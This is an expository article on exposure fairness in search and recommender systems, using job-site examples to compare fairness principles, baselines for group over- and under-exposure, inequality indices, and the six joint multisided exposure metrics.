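# Multisided exposure fairness in recommendation and search: over-exposure, under-exposure and the assumption that all attention is beneficial

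## Exposure, ranking and the people affected

Recommender systems and search engines rank songs, news stories, flats to rent and people to hire. People look at the top of a list far more than at the bottom, so the ranking also determines who gets attention. A branch of computer science that took shape around 2017 and 2018 studies whether this attention is distributed fairly. Its central quantity is exposure, the probability that a user looks at an item, which researchers estimate from the item's position in the ranking. Work on multisided exposure fairness starts from the observation that several parties have a stake in this distribution and may want different things.

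Much of this literature uses a job site as its example. Suppose the site recommends openings to job seekers, and two firms, A and B, advertise jobs that suit a given job seeker equally well. A's job ranks first and B's second. If the site swaps them, B can expect more applications and A fewer, while the job seeker loses nothing. But if the swap puts a badly paid job above a well-paid one, and the site makes it only for women, then women lose, and so does the firm with the better job, which gets fewer applications from them.

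In their survey monograph *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) treat places in a ranking as rivalrous goods, because only one item can hold each place. They also point out that the parties can switch roles. In job recommendation, the job seeker is the user, who receives the results, and the employer is the provider, whose items the system ranks. The same site may also have a search tool for recruiters, where the recruiter is the user and the job seekers' profiles are the items.

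### From position to exposure

Eye-tracking studies directly measure how much attention the top results get. *Modelling Search and Session Effectiveness* (Wicaksono, 2020), a doctoral thesis that draws on logs from the Australasian job site Seek.com, reviews several of these studies. In one study of 41 people using Google, about 65 percent went down the list in order, deciding whether to open each result before looking at the next. Another 15 percent read the whole list before opening anything, and the rest mixed the two approaches.

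Clicks are harder to interpret because the top result is often both the best and the most visible. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) separated these two effects by changing the order of results on a major search engine and measuring how the clicks changed. Such swap experiments are now a standard way to estimate position bias, the advantage an item gets from its position alone.

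Researchers estimate the exposure at each position in a list with a browsing model, a formula for how attention falls from top to bottom. The simplest model in wide use comes from *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Moffat and Zobel, 2008). It assumes that the user always looks at the first item. After each item, the user continues to the next with a fixed probability γ, called the patience parameter, and otherwise stops. The user must continue r − 1 times to reach rank r, so the exposure at that rank is γ^(r−1). The middle column below uses γ = 0.8, and the outer two show how much exposure changes with other values of γ.

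| Rank | Impatient user (γ = 0.5) | γ = 0.8 | Patient user (γ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.512 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

A value near 0.8 is reasonable for web search, where Wicaksono found that 0.78 worked best on a set of 1,500 queries. The model is still crude. On Seek.com's desktop site, the probability of reading on changes abruptly at ranks 20 and 40, where the user has to click through to a new page, and one study of mobile phones found that the second result drew more views than the first. A more basic problem is that attention to a result depends on the results above it. Craswell and Taylor found that a simple decay of attention over ranks fitted their click data poorly. A "cascade" model, in which users read from the top and leave as soon as they find something worthwhile, did best for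 the early ranks.

This matters for fairness because a good item near the top reduces the exposure of everything below it. If γ is 0.8 and half of all users stop after seeing a suitable job, a suitable job in first place cuts the exposure of the second from 0.8 to 0.4.

The simple formulas also disagree with one another. Another common formula sets exposure at rank r to 1/log₂(1 + r). At rank 5 it gives 0.39, close to the 0.41 in the table, but at rank 20 it gives 0.23, while the patience model with γ = 0.8 gives 0.014. The choice of browsing model can therefore change who is judged to get too little exposure, especially when items are far down the list.

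### Why a fixed order cannot be equal

Firms A and B have equally good jobs, but under the patience model with γ = 0.8, any fixed order gives one job an exposure of 1 and the other 0.8. Better relevance estimates would not close this gap, because the site's estimates are already right. If the site instead tosses a coin to choose the order on each visit, each job comes first half the time and has an expected exposure of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9.

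A stochastic ranking policy draws each ranking at random from a distribution, so that items can share the top places over many draws. This is fair only on average, because each visitor still sees one item above another. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that a person who repeats a search sees the same ranking and items share the top places across users.

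Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, use three quantities to measure such a policy. System exposure is the expected exposure that the system under study gives each item for each user. Target exposure is what an item would get under an ideal policy, as defined by a chosen principle of fairness. Random exposure is what an item would get if the system chose uniformly at random among all possible rankings.

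Suppose the site lists 100 openings, only A and B suit a particular job seeker, and equally suitable jobs deserve equal exposure. The target exposure is then 0.9 each for A and B and about 0.03 for each of the other 98, which share the places from third down. Random exposure is 0.05 for every job. If the site puts A first in 70 percent of draws and B first in the rest, system exposure is 0.94 for A and 0.86 for B. A gets 0.04 more than its target and B gets 0.04 less. Under a fixed order, each would miss its target by 0.1.

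Both jobs are far above random exposure in all of these cases, so whether B has a complaint depends on the baseline. The choice of baseline is more contentious in comparisons between groups. Wu and colleagues build six metrics from the gap between system and target exposure, for individuals and groups on both sides.

### Three principles for sharing exposure

For decades, the guiding rule for ranking was the probability ranking principle, which sorts items by how likely they are to be relevant. This order maximizes most standard measures of usefulness to the user. Singh and Joachims asked whether this order is still appropriate when the items are job seekers.

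The paper's example is a recruiter's search that returns six applicants. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77 percent of employers making the search would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by score puts all the men above the women. With the logarithmic formula, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. The women get 45 percent less exposure, though their average relevance is 0.03 lower. The paper's text gives the gap as 30 percent, which does not match its own formula.

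The most relevant remedy here is to give each group exposure in proportion to its merit, using relevance as a proxy for merit. The ratio of average exposure to average relevance must be the same for both groups. The women would then get about 96 percent of the men's exposure, up from 55 percent. Singh and Joachims choose the probability of each item appearing at each rank to make the results as useful to the searcher as possible under this constraint. By a classical theorem, the solution can be written as a weighted mixture of ordinary rankings, and the site picks one at random according to the weights.

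A fairness constraint may only slightly reduce the quality of the searcher's results. In a nearly identical version of the example, forcing the two groups to have equal average exposure, whatever their merit, lowered a standard score of ranking quality from 3.819 to 3.803. Equal exposure would reduce quality much more if the women's scores were close to zero, since irrelevant applicants would then fill about half of the top places. Proportionality is one of three constraints that Singh and Joachims work out, and they expect the right choice to vary with the application. They also concede that a constraint on groups leaves the individuals inside each group as unequal as before, unless each group has only one member.

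Working independently in the same year, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) started from the individual in *Equity of Attention*. No single ranking can match attention to relevance for everyone, so they add both up over a series of rankings and ask that each person or item receive total attention in proportion to total relevance. An item that gets too little attention in one ranking therefore rises in later ones. Their algorithm handles searches one at a time. It tracks how much attention each item has received and how much it deserved, and reorders each new list to shrink the discrepancies while keeping that list's quality above a set minimum.

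They tested it on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. When they repeated one ranking in order of relevance, total unfairness grew linearly. When they let the algorithm reorder freely and assumed that only the first place gets any attention, unfairness fell almost to zero each time every listing had had a turn in first place. That took as many rankings as there were listings (3,944 in Boston), so some hosts could wait a long time for attention. The method also needs items of similar relevance. On artificial data where relevance dropped exponentially down the list, requiring a ranking quality of at least 0.5 prevented the algorithm from changing the order. *What's in a Query* (2025) builds on the idea by comparing cumulative attention with cumulative relevance over a stream of searches.

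The third principle, equal expected exposure, applies to one information need at a time. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) propose it in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*. For a given need, every item should have the same expected exposure as any other item of the same relevance. The target of 0.9 for A and B follows from this principle. They object to adding up exposure across needs because a system might make up for an item's lost exposure under the wrong need. For example, a nursing vacancy that was shown to too few nurses could be shown to lorry drivers instead, which would benefit nobody. Biega and colleagues' quality floor limits this but does not rule it out.

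Diaz and colleagues score a system by the squared distance between its exposure and a target exposure. One part of the score measures how unequally the system spreads exposure, and another measures how much of it goes to relevant items. In their experiments, spreading exposure more equally meant that less of it went to relevant items. Shuffling the entire catalogue on every visit would spread exposure most equally, but it would be useless because it ignores relevance.

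The three principles can give different results for the case that started the discussion. Proportionality to merit shrinks the exposure gap between the male and female applicants because their scores are close. Equal expected exposure protects only items of the same grade, and its ideal policy always ranks a higher grade above a lower one. If each of the six scores counts as its own grade, the men always belong on top and the women have no grievance under this principle, but if all six applicants count simply as "relevant", they should share the places equally. The result therefore depends on how coarse the grades are, and setting them requires a judgement about which differences between people ought to matter.

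All three also accept the relevance scores as given. Singh and Joachims note in passing that the women's slightly lower scores might come from 3 percent of employers being biased against women, but they don't address the problem. Biega and colleagues partly allow for such bias by suggesting equal attention regardless of relevance when the scores are suspect and cannot be corrected. Another objection is that exposure is the wrong thing to divide. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) gives a counterexample in which exposure is proportional to merit but some items would still do better with another item's share.

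### Who has a stake

These principles protect the people or items being ranked. Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, took a wider view, distinguishing the consumers of recommendations, the providers, and the platform that brings them together and profits from the match. Burke argued that some systems raise fairness questions on only one side. A bank that recommends its own credit cards has to be fair to its customers, but there are no competing providers. On Kiva, a site where people lend small sums to entrepreneurs in poor countries, the lenders are in effect donors, so the fairness that matters is fairness to the entrepreneurs.

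A job site has to be fair to both job seekers and employers. Men and women with similar qualifications should see jobs of similar rank and salary, and jobs at minority-owned firms should reach the most desirable candidates as often as jobs at white-owned firms do. Burke points out that job seekers can be treated unequally without anyone intending it. If men are more hopeful about well-paid jobs and click on them more often, a system that learns from clicks will show men more of them. Providers, here the employers, cannot seek out recommendations and must wait for a suitable user to arrive. For a small employer that may happen rarely, so if the system misses one chance to recommend its jobs, it may not get another soon.

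Researchers have been slow to follow Burke on this. The survey *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that the large majority of work on fairness in recommendation considered only one side.

Ekstrand and colleagues also consider subjects, the people an item depicts or describes, who may neither search nor supply anything. When someone searches for pictures of a "CEO" and gets mostly white men, the women and non-white executives missing from the page did not upload the photographs and may never learn of the search. Two employers can fairly alternate in first place because applications add up over time, but alternating between a page of male executives and a mixed page may not be fair to subjects, because each visitor forms an impression from the page they see.

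Results also affect people whom they do not depict individually. On a food delivery service, recommendations that match diners with restaurants also determine which drivers get the awkward, badly tipped trips. Wu and colleagues include in this category members of historically marginalised groups, who can suffer from how a system portrays their group even if they never use the system.

### Two questions about users, two kinds of harm

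Researchers assess fairness to users in two ways. The first is by quality of service, or how relevant or useful each user's results are. A system is unfair in this respect if, for example, its results suit men better than women. The second is by what the results contain. A woman and a man might each be shown ten jobs they are well qualified for, and both might rate their lists highly, even though the man's jobs pay 50% more. Measuring only quality of service would not reveal this disparity.

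Clicks can also hide the problem, because people can only choose from what they are shown. A user who is happy to click on items in one list might have preferred the list that someone else received. Ekstrand and colleagues compare this with estate agents in the United States who steered minority buyers towards a limited set of neighbourhoods, a practice that the Fair Housing Act forbids. The buyers may have been shown good houses, but their complaint was that they were not shown the others.

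Steering of this sort is an allocative harm (Ekstrand and colleagues call it distributional), in which somebody loses a resource or an opportunity, such as a home, a job or an income. A representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, as when search results spread a stereotype or leave girls unable to picture themselves as chief executives. Ekstrand and colleagues credit the idea to Crawford and warn that the two kinds of harm can't be cleanly separated. If a recruiter's search tool ranks minority candidates low, those candidates lose interviews. The recruiter may also conclude that such candidates are rarer than they are, which can hurt people who were never in the database.

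In that case, more exposure for the candidates would ease both harms, but more exposure does not always help. Wu and colleagues' example of representational harm is online advertising that disproportionately suggested searches for arrest records alongside first names common among Black Americans. The people affected would have been better off with less exposure.

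## What counts as over-exposure and under-exposure of a group

Suppose ten openings match a job seeker's search, five of them at minority-owned firms. Six of the ten suit the job seeker, and four of those are at minority-owned firms. Over many visits, the site gives the minority-owned firms' jobs 60 percent of all exposure. The site over-exposes these firms if the standard is their share of all the openings, which is 50 percent, but under-exposes them if the standard is their share of the suitable openings, which is 66.7 percent.

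Both calculations are correct, so "over-exposure" and "under-exposure" mean little without a stated baseline. The audience also has to be stated, because exposure can differ between groups of users. If the site has equal numbers of women and men, and these jobs get 80 percent of the exposure among women and 40 percent among men, the average is still 60 percent. Against the 66.7 percent baseline, the jobs are over-exposed to women and under-exposed to men, which the overall figure does not show.

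### Four baselines

A baseline is the share of exposure that a group ought to get. Four are in common use, and each is a simple fraction:

- **Catalogue share:** the group's items divided by all items. Random exposure gives each group this share.
- **Relevance share:** the summed relevance of the group's items divided by the summed relevance of all items.
- **Population share:** the group's share of some population outside the ranking, such as all firms in a city or all people in the world.
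- **Equal amount per provider:** the number of providers in the group divided by the number of all providers.

The last two need more facts about the example. Suppose minority owners run 30 percent of the firms in the city, and the group's five openings come from five small firms while the other five come from two large ones.

| Baseline | Group's share | At 60 percent, the group is |
|---|---|---|
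| Catalogue | 5/10 = 50% | over-exposed by 10 points |
| Relevance | 4/6 = 66.7% | under-exposed by 6.7 points |
| Population | 30% | over-exposed by 30 points |
| Equal per provider | 5/7 = 71.4% | under-exposed by 11.4 points |

Each verdict depends on a value judgement. People who choose the catalogue baseline treat every listed item as equally entitled to attention, whether or not it is useful to the user. A firm could then triple its share by posting the same job three times. People who choose the relevance baseline think attention should go to items that serve the user, but they have to trust the relevance scores. Those who prefer a population baseline suspect that both the catalogue and the scores reflect past exclusion, and they may ask the site to make up for barriers it did not create. Giving every provider the same amount of attention makes sense if each firm's livelihood matters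 equally, but a company with fifty vacancies then gets no more attention than a company with one.

*Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026), a review of search in fields such as medicine and law, leaves the choice between parity and relevance to the developer. Some evaluators combine baselines instead. In the fair ranking track at TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign for search systems, systems ranked Wikipedia articles for the coordinators of editing projects. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023), the target for each group was the average of its share of the relevant articles and its share of the world population. For gender, the *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (2023) replaced the population figure with equal shares. In the job example, the target would be 48.3 percent, the average of 66.7 and 30 percent, so the group would be over-exposed.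 Giving the two baselines equal weight is also a value judgement.

The relevance baseline has more than one version. Under equal expected exposure, proposed by Diaz and colleagues, the six suitable jobs share the top six places equally and the four unsuitable ones share the rest. If the list shows all ten jobs and users continue from each job to the next with probability 0.8, the group's target is 59.4 percent. This is below 66.7 percent because the unsuitable jobs at the bottom still get some attention, and only one of those four belongs to the group. A share of 60 percent is therefore very close to the target under this version.

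Another approach is to equalize the impact of exposure, which is roughly exposure weighted by relevance. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes this rule and notes that a group with low relevance then needs more recommendations. In the example, four of the five jobs from minority-owned firms are suitable, compared with two of the five from other firms. If exposure is spread evenly within each group, the other firms would need twice as much of it to get the same impact. The minority-owned firms would then get 33.3 percent of the exposure, despite having more suitable jobs.

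### Totals, averages and inequality inside a group

A group's total exposure can be low while its average exposure per item is high. If a group supplies two of ten jobs and gets 30 percent of the exposure, its total is less than half of the other group's. But its jobs average 15 percent each, compared with 8.75 percent for the other group's jobs.

Researchers use "demographic parity" for two different rules. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), an overview, defines a group's exposure as the average over its items, and parity as equal averages across groups. This is the catalogue baseline, which would give the group 20 percent of exposure. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) applies the same rule to each query. Ekstrand and colleagues define a group's exposure as a total, so parity means equal totals and the group would get 50 percent.

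Neither the total nor the average shows how a group's exposure is divided among its members. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, measure this with the generalized entropy index, a family of inequality measures from welfare economics. They score each provider by the average exposure of its items and divide that score by the mean over all providers. The resulting ratio, s, is 1 for a provider with average exposure. For M providers, the index is

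GEI(α) = Σ(s^α − 1) / (M·α·(α − 1)),

with separate logarithmic formulas when α is 0 or 1. It is zero when every provider has the same score. By default, then, the ideal is equal average exposure per item for every provider, which again gives each provider its catalogue share. The same formula works with other baselines if each provider's exposure is first divided by its target.

The index is exactly the sum of inequality between groups and inequality within them. The between-group part is the value of the index when each provider's score is replaced with its group's average, and the within-group part is the remainder.

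Two sites each list four firms, two in each group. On the first site, both firms in one group have a ratio of 1.5 and both in the other have 0.5. With α = 2, the index is 0.125, and all of it is inequality between the groups. On the second site, each group has one firm at 1.5 and one at 0.5. The index is still 0.125, but all of it is inequality within the groups. Comparing group averages would miss the inequality on the second site, where two of the four firms get a third of the exposure of the other two.

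Li and colleagues found similar differences when they tested eight fairness methods on data about video games, Amazon products and beers. On the Amazon data, two of the methods, CPFair and PMMF, had similar total inequality at α = 0 (0.35 and 0.30) with the same underlying recommender. With brands grouped by catalogue size, CPFair's remaining inequality was mostly within groups, while PMMF's was split more evenly within and between groups. This split also depends on how the groups are drawn. On the video game data, grouping publishers by how often people played their games usually put far more of the inequality between groups than grouping them by catalogue size.

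The choice of α determines whether under-exposure or over-exposure counts more, because low values give more weight to providers with very little exposure and high values to those with a great deal. On the beer data, with one of the two recommenders, FairRec was the fairest method at α = 0 and 0.5, and ElasticRank was the fairest at 1 and 2. On the Amazon data, one method improved the Gini coefficient, the usual single measure of inequality, from 0.918 to 0.894 but worsened GEI(0) from 9.5 to 13.2.

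GEI(0) cannot be computed when a provider gets no exposure. Li and colleagues avoid this by adding a tiny amount to every score, but on the video game data, the amount they chose changed which of two methods looked fairer. They also merged all providers with fewer than ten items into one, which can hide inequality among the smallest providers. In the video game data, this affected 52 publishers that together held 27 percent of the items.

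### The right total for the wrong items

A group can get exactly the share of exposure it is due even when that exposure goes to the wrong members. Suppose the job site recommends one opening per email, and two thirds of its emails recommend a job at a minority-owned firm, which matches the group's share of relevance. If all of those emails recommend the one job in the group that does not suit the job seeker, the group's four suitable jobs get no exposure and most of the emails are useless to the job seeker.

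Ekstrand and colleagues point out that several group measures allow this because they add up a group's exposure and relevance separately before comparing them. A system could even pick items from each group at random and still score well. They propose computing each item's over-exposure or under-exposure first and then combining the results by group. This works only if an excess on one item cannot cancel a shortfall on another, for instance if shortfalls are added up separately or each gap is squared before adding. Without either safeguard, the gaps in the email example add up to zero, because the unsuitable job is 66.7 points above its target and each of the four suitable jobs is 16.7 points below.

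The same thing can happen across searches, as with the nursing vacancy shown to lorry drivers. Suppose nursing and driving searches are equally common and have equally many suitable openings. A group of firms with all the suitable nursing jobs and none of the suitable driving jobs then has a relevance share of 50 percent. A site could match that share by showing the group's jobs only to drivers. Equal expected exposure avoids this by treating each search separately, but Ekstrand and colleagues note that separate treatment is hard in recommendation, where each user's needs are more or less unique, so no request repeats often enough to average over.

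### How easily a document can be found

Retrievability, an older measure from search research, doesn't require dividing documents into groups. It measures how easily a search system finds a document over a large set of queries. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) describes its simplest form, which counts the queries for which the document appears among the top results, such as the top ten. Researchers then compute the Gini coefficient of these counts, which is 0 if every document is equally easy to find and close to 1 if a few documents fill nearly all the top places. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) traces this approach back to keyword search and develops a counterpart for neural search. This counterpart can predict which documents will be hard to find before anyone runs a query.

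The collection-wide Gini coefficient in effect applies an equal-amount baseline to documents. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a family of similar measures for recommendation that ignore relevance and generally rate recommendations as fairer when exposure is more uniform across items.

Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) object in *T-Retrievability* that this penalizes good search engines, because some documents are relevant to more queries than others. Suppose a collection has ten pages on heart disease and ten on a rare disorder, and that 90 queries concern heart disease and 10 the disorder. A search engine that returns all ten relevant pages for every query gives each heart disease page a count of 90 and each page on the disorder a count of 10. The Gini coefficient is 0.4 across all 20 pages but zero within each topic, because the engine treats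 pages on the same topic alike.

Chang and colleagues therefore sorted about 101,000 real Bing queries into 5,000 topics, computed a Gini coefficient for each topic and averaged the results. They also replaced the simple count with a score that gives more weight to documents ranked nearer the top. Of the five systems they compared, a neural model called SPLADE was the most equal over the whole collection (0.395) but the least equal on the topic average (0.306). Mono-T5, a language model that reorders the results of a keyword search, was third over the whole collection (0.443) but the most equal on the topic average (0.282).

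The two measures differ because the collection-wide coefficient includes differences in how much people ask about each topic, while the topic version mostly compares documents that compete for the same kind of query. This brings the topic version closer to a relevance baseline without using relevance labels, but its results still depend on how the topics are drawn. SPLADE did much better relative to the other systems when queries were grouped by shared words instead of by meaning. In the topic with the most unequal results, SPLADE was also fairer than Mono-T5 (0.58 against 0.71). The topic averages of all five systems lie within 0.024 of one another, so the new order is better evidence of how much the choice of measure matters than of which system is fairest.

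### Relevance as a measure of merit

The relevance baseline is the most widely defended of the four, but it can build past discrimination into the target exposure. Relevance scores often come from clicks, and people may click less on an item because of who supplies it. Suppose job seekers click on suitable jobs at minority-owned firms only 60 percent as often as on equally suitable jobs elsewhere. A site that learns from clicks will score the group's four suitable jobs at a total of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, and the other firms' two at 2. The group's relevance share falls from 66.7 to 54.5 percent, so its 60 percent of exposure now looks like over-exposure. If the site lowers the group's exposure to match, it will take exposure away from firms that already had too little.

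Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, model group membership bias as a factor that multiplies the affected group's true relevance. They simulated it on data from web search, academic search, film ratings and an Indian university entrance exam. With a factor of 0.6, the ratio of the affected group's target exposure to the other group's fell to between 60 and 64 percent of its proper level in most of the data sets. Because the bias was simulated, these results don't show how common it is in practice.

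The swap experiments that reveal position bias do not work here, because a search engine cannot change who owns a job. Vardasbi and colleagues instead assume that true relevance has the same distribution in both groups, and look for the factor that makes the two groups' observed scores match. They apply this assumption across many queries together, because applying it to each query separately would amount to requiring equal exposure for every query. When the true factor was 0.6, their estimates ranged from 0.55 to 0.65, and the correction restored most of the lost target exposure.

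If the groups really differ, however, the method will wrongly count the difference as bias. Its estimates were least accurate for the entrance exam, where it put a true factor of 0.8 at 0.73. Clicks alone cannot show whether a gap comes from bias or from a real difference. Vardasbi and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume equal distributions when there is no justified reason to expect a difference. They also limit the method to cases with an objective standard of relevance, such as hiring, and exclude personal choices such as finding a roommate.

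Even if relevance scores were unbiased, relevance might not be the same as desert. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) argues that researchers use relevance as a proxy for deservedness without defining deservedness. The paper sets five conditions that relevance scores should meet before being used this way: credibility, consistency, stability, comparability and availability. Vardasbi and colleagues cite its finding that scores learned from clicks can fail some of these conditions. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026), which uses bank loans as its example, defines the deserved outcome as the one that accords with a person's actions, efforts or abilities, and notes that this outcome cannot be verified from the data. Relevance often depends on other things. For example, a job may suit someone because it is near their home, rather than because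 of anything the employer has achieved.

The relevance baseline is better defended by how useful the results are than by what providers deserve. Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish reward, which justifies unequal shares by unequal contributions, from fitness, which gives goods to those who can make the best use of them. They place many search and recommendation systems under fitness. On that view, the nearby employer gets more exposure because the job seeker can use the job, whether or not the employer has earned it. This justifies showing suitable jobs first, but it does not show that the result is fair to an employer who loses exposure.

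Wu and colleagues accept that relevance labels probably carry historical bias, and suggest that random exposure may be a reasonable target for groups instead. Random exposure is the catalogue baseline, so the target for minority-owned firms would be 50 percent however biased the clicks were. If the labels are accurate, though, the switch would give these firms 16.7 points less exposure than their suitable jobs justify.

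Changing exposure to meet a fairness target can also make recommendations less relevant. When Wu and colleagues added randomness to film recommendations, they found, as Diaz and colleagues had, that relevant films got less exposure as overall exposure came closer to random. A site can meet a group target without randomizing all its recommendations, because it can still choose the best jobs within each group. In the email example, it could divide half of its emails among the group's four suitable jobs and half between the other firms' two. Every recommendation would be suitable, but each of the four would get 12.5 percent of exposure and each of the two would get 25 percent. If a group had no suitable jobs for a particular search, the site could meet the target only by recommending unsuitable ones.

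The catalogue is also shaped by history. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a study of book recommendation in which women made up a larger share of the authors people read or rated than of those in the Library of Congress catalogue. A recommender that matched women's exposure to their share of that catalogue would show them less often than readers already chose them.

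## Measuring exposure between groups of users and groups of items

An overall figure can hide opposite errors for women and men, so an evaluator has to group the users as well as the items. Wu and colleagues do this with joint multisided exposure (JME) fairness. Its six metrics combine three levels of users (individuals, groups and all users together) with two levels of items (individuals and groups). Diaz and colleagues had already proposed the two metrics for individual users, and the other four are new.

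### One formula, six metrics

All six metrics start from the gap between the system exposure E and the target exposure E\* of an item d for a user u:

gap(u, d) = E(u, d) − E\*(u, d).

The gap is positive if the user sees the item too often and negative if the user sees it too rarely. For a group of users U and a group of items D, the average gap is

gap(U, D) = Σ p(u|U) · p(d|D) · gap(u, d),

where the sum runs over every pair of a user in U and an item in D. The weights p(u|U) add up to 1 over the users in the group, and the weights p(d|D) add up to 1 over the items. The simplest choice is to weight all members equally, but Wu and colleagues also allow more weight for frequent users or popular items.

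The group-to-group metric, GG-F, squares each of these average gaps and takes the mean over all pairs of groups. With m groups of users and n groups of items,

GG-F = (1 / (m · n)) · Σ gap(U, D)².

A score of zero is best. The other five metrics use the same formula with different groups. If every user is a group of one, GG-F becomes IG-F, and if every item is a group of one, it becomes GI-F. Doing both gives II-F. Putting all users into a single group gives AG-F if the items are grouped and AI-F if they are not.

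| Metric | Formula | A complaint it covers on a job site |
|---|---|---|
| II-F | mean of gap(u, d)² over users and items | A job seeker rarely sees some of the jobs she is qualified for |
| IG-F | mean of gap(u, D)² over users and item groups | A job seeker sees mostly low-paid jobs |
| GI-F | mean of gap(U, d)² over user groups and items | Women rarely see a particular job |
| GG-F | mean of gap(U, D)² over user groups and item groups | Women see mostly low-paid jobs |
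| AI-F | mean of gap(all, d)² over items | Hardly anyone sees a particular job |
| AG-F | mean of gap(all, D)² over item groups | Hardly anyone sees the jobs at minority-owned firms |

The paper gives two inconsistent definitions of AI-F. Equation 11 is a mean over items, as in the table, but equation 12 omits the factor 1/|D|, where |D| is the number of items in the catalogue. With 3,706 films, equation 12 gives a score 3,706 times as high. This doesn't change the order of systems on a single catalogue, but it matters when comparing AI-F across catalogues or adding it to another metric. Wu and colleagues almost certainly intended the mean, since the text describes a mean and the other five metrics are all means.

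### Six job sites with the same individual error

Wu and colleagues illustrate the metrics with four candidates, two men and two women, and four jobs, two high-paid and two low-paid. Every job suits every candidate. The site displays one job at a time and the candidate always looks at it, so each job has a target exposure of 0.25 for each candidate.

Suppose the site shows the men only the two high-paid jobs and the women only the two low-paid jobs, each job half of the time. Every exposure is then either 0.5 or 0, and every gap is either 0.25 or −0.25. Both gaps square to 0.0625, which is therefore the value of II-F. Grouping the jobs by pay does not change the score, because each candidate has the same gap for both jobs in a pay group. Grouping the candidates by gender does not change it either, because both men have the same gaps and so do both women. IG-F, GI-F and GG-F are therefore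 also 0.0625. But AI-F and AG-F are zero, because the men's excess exposure to each high-paid job cancels the women's shortfall, and the reverse holds for each low-paid job.

Now suppose one man and one woman each see the first high-paid job half of the time and the first low-paid job the other half, while the other man and woman split their time the same way between the second job of each kind. Every gap is still 0.25 or −0.25, so II-F is again 0.0625. The other five scores are zero because each candidate sees high-paid and low-paid jobs equally often, and each gender sees all four jobs equally often.

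The table gives the scores for these two sites and four others that fit Wu and colleagues' descriptions. H1 and H2 are the high-paid jobs, and L1 and L2 are the low-paid ones. Each candidate sees two jobs, each half of the time.

| Site | II-F | IG-F | GI-F | GG-F | AI-F | AG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One man and one woman see H1 and L1, the others H2 and L2 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
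| 2. One man and one woman see H1 and H2, the others L1 and L2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Men see H1 and L1, women H2 and L2 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Everyone sees H1 and L1 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 5. Men see H1 and H2, women L1 and L2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Everyone sees H1 and H2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

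An evaluator with only II-F could not tell these sites apart. An evaluator with only AI-F and AG-F would give site 5 a perfect score, although it shows women none of the well-paid jobs. AG-F can also miss segregation when jobs are grouped by the employer's race. Wu and colleagues describe a site that sends Black job seekers to Black-owned firms and white job seekers to white-owned firms. Each group of firms could get its full share of exposure overall, so AG-F would be zero, but GG-F would reveal the segregation.

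The scores do not show who gains. Because GG-F squares the gaps, site 5 would score the same if women saw the high-paid jobs and men the low-paid ones. An evaluator who finds a high GG-F therefore needs to look at the unsquared group gaps. The metrics also do not measure whether an item is good or bad for the person who sees it, so site 6 scores worst on all six even though its candidates see only well-paid jobs.

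### What a zero score guarantees

II-F is zero only if every gap is zero, and then all the other scores are zero too. The remaining relations follow from averaging zeros:

- If IG-F or GI-F is zero, so is GG-F.
- If GI-F is zero, so is AI-F.
- If GG-F or AI-F is zero, so is AG-F.

None of these implications holds in reverse, as the six sites show. Site 3, for example, has a GG-F of zero but a GI-F of 0.0625. The implications from user groups to all users hold only if the user weights are consistent. If an evaluator weights users by how often they visit when averaging within each gender, but equally when averaging over everyone, GI-F can be zero while AI-F is not.

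The group metrics add up the gaps before squaring them, so an excess for one person or item can cancel a shortfall for another. Ekstrand and colleagues warned of this weakness, which explains the zeros for site 2. One woman there sees only high-paid jobs and the other sees only low-paid jobs. On average, women see the right mixture, so GG-F is zero, but the second woman gets no benefit from what the first one sees. IG-F detects the problem because it does not average over users.

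Errors can also cancel when groups are defined by only one attribute at a time. Suppose that on site 2 the two candidates who see the high-paid jobs are a Black man and a white woman, and the two who see the low-paid jobs are a white man and a Black woman. GG-F is zero whether the candidates are grouped by gender or by race. If they are grouped by both, each candidate is in a separate group and GG-F is 0.0625. The formula allows such combined groups, but Wu and colleagues have not studied whether it deals adequately with people who belong to several marginalised groups.

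*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis by Theresia Rampisela, gives a real example of averages hiding differences, though it is about recommendation quality rather than exposure. Two handpicked groups of 11 and 901 users received recommendations of similar average quality. The Gini coefficient was only 0.037 between the groups but 0.446 between individual users. Across eight recommenders and three data sets, Rampisela found that group scores hid inequality between individuals however the users were grouped.

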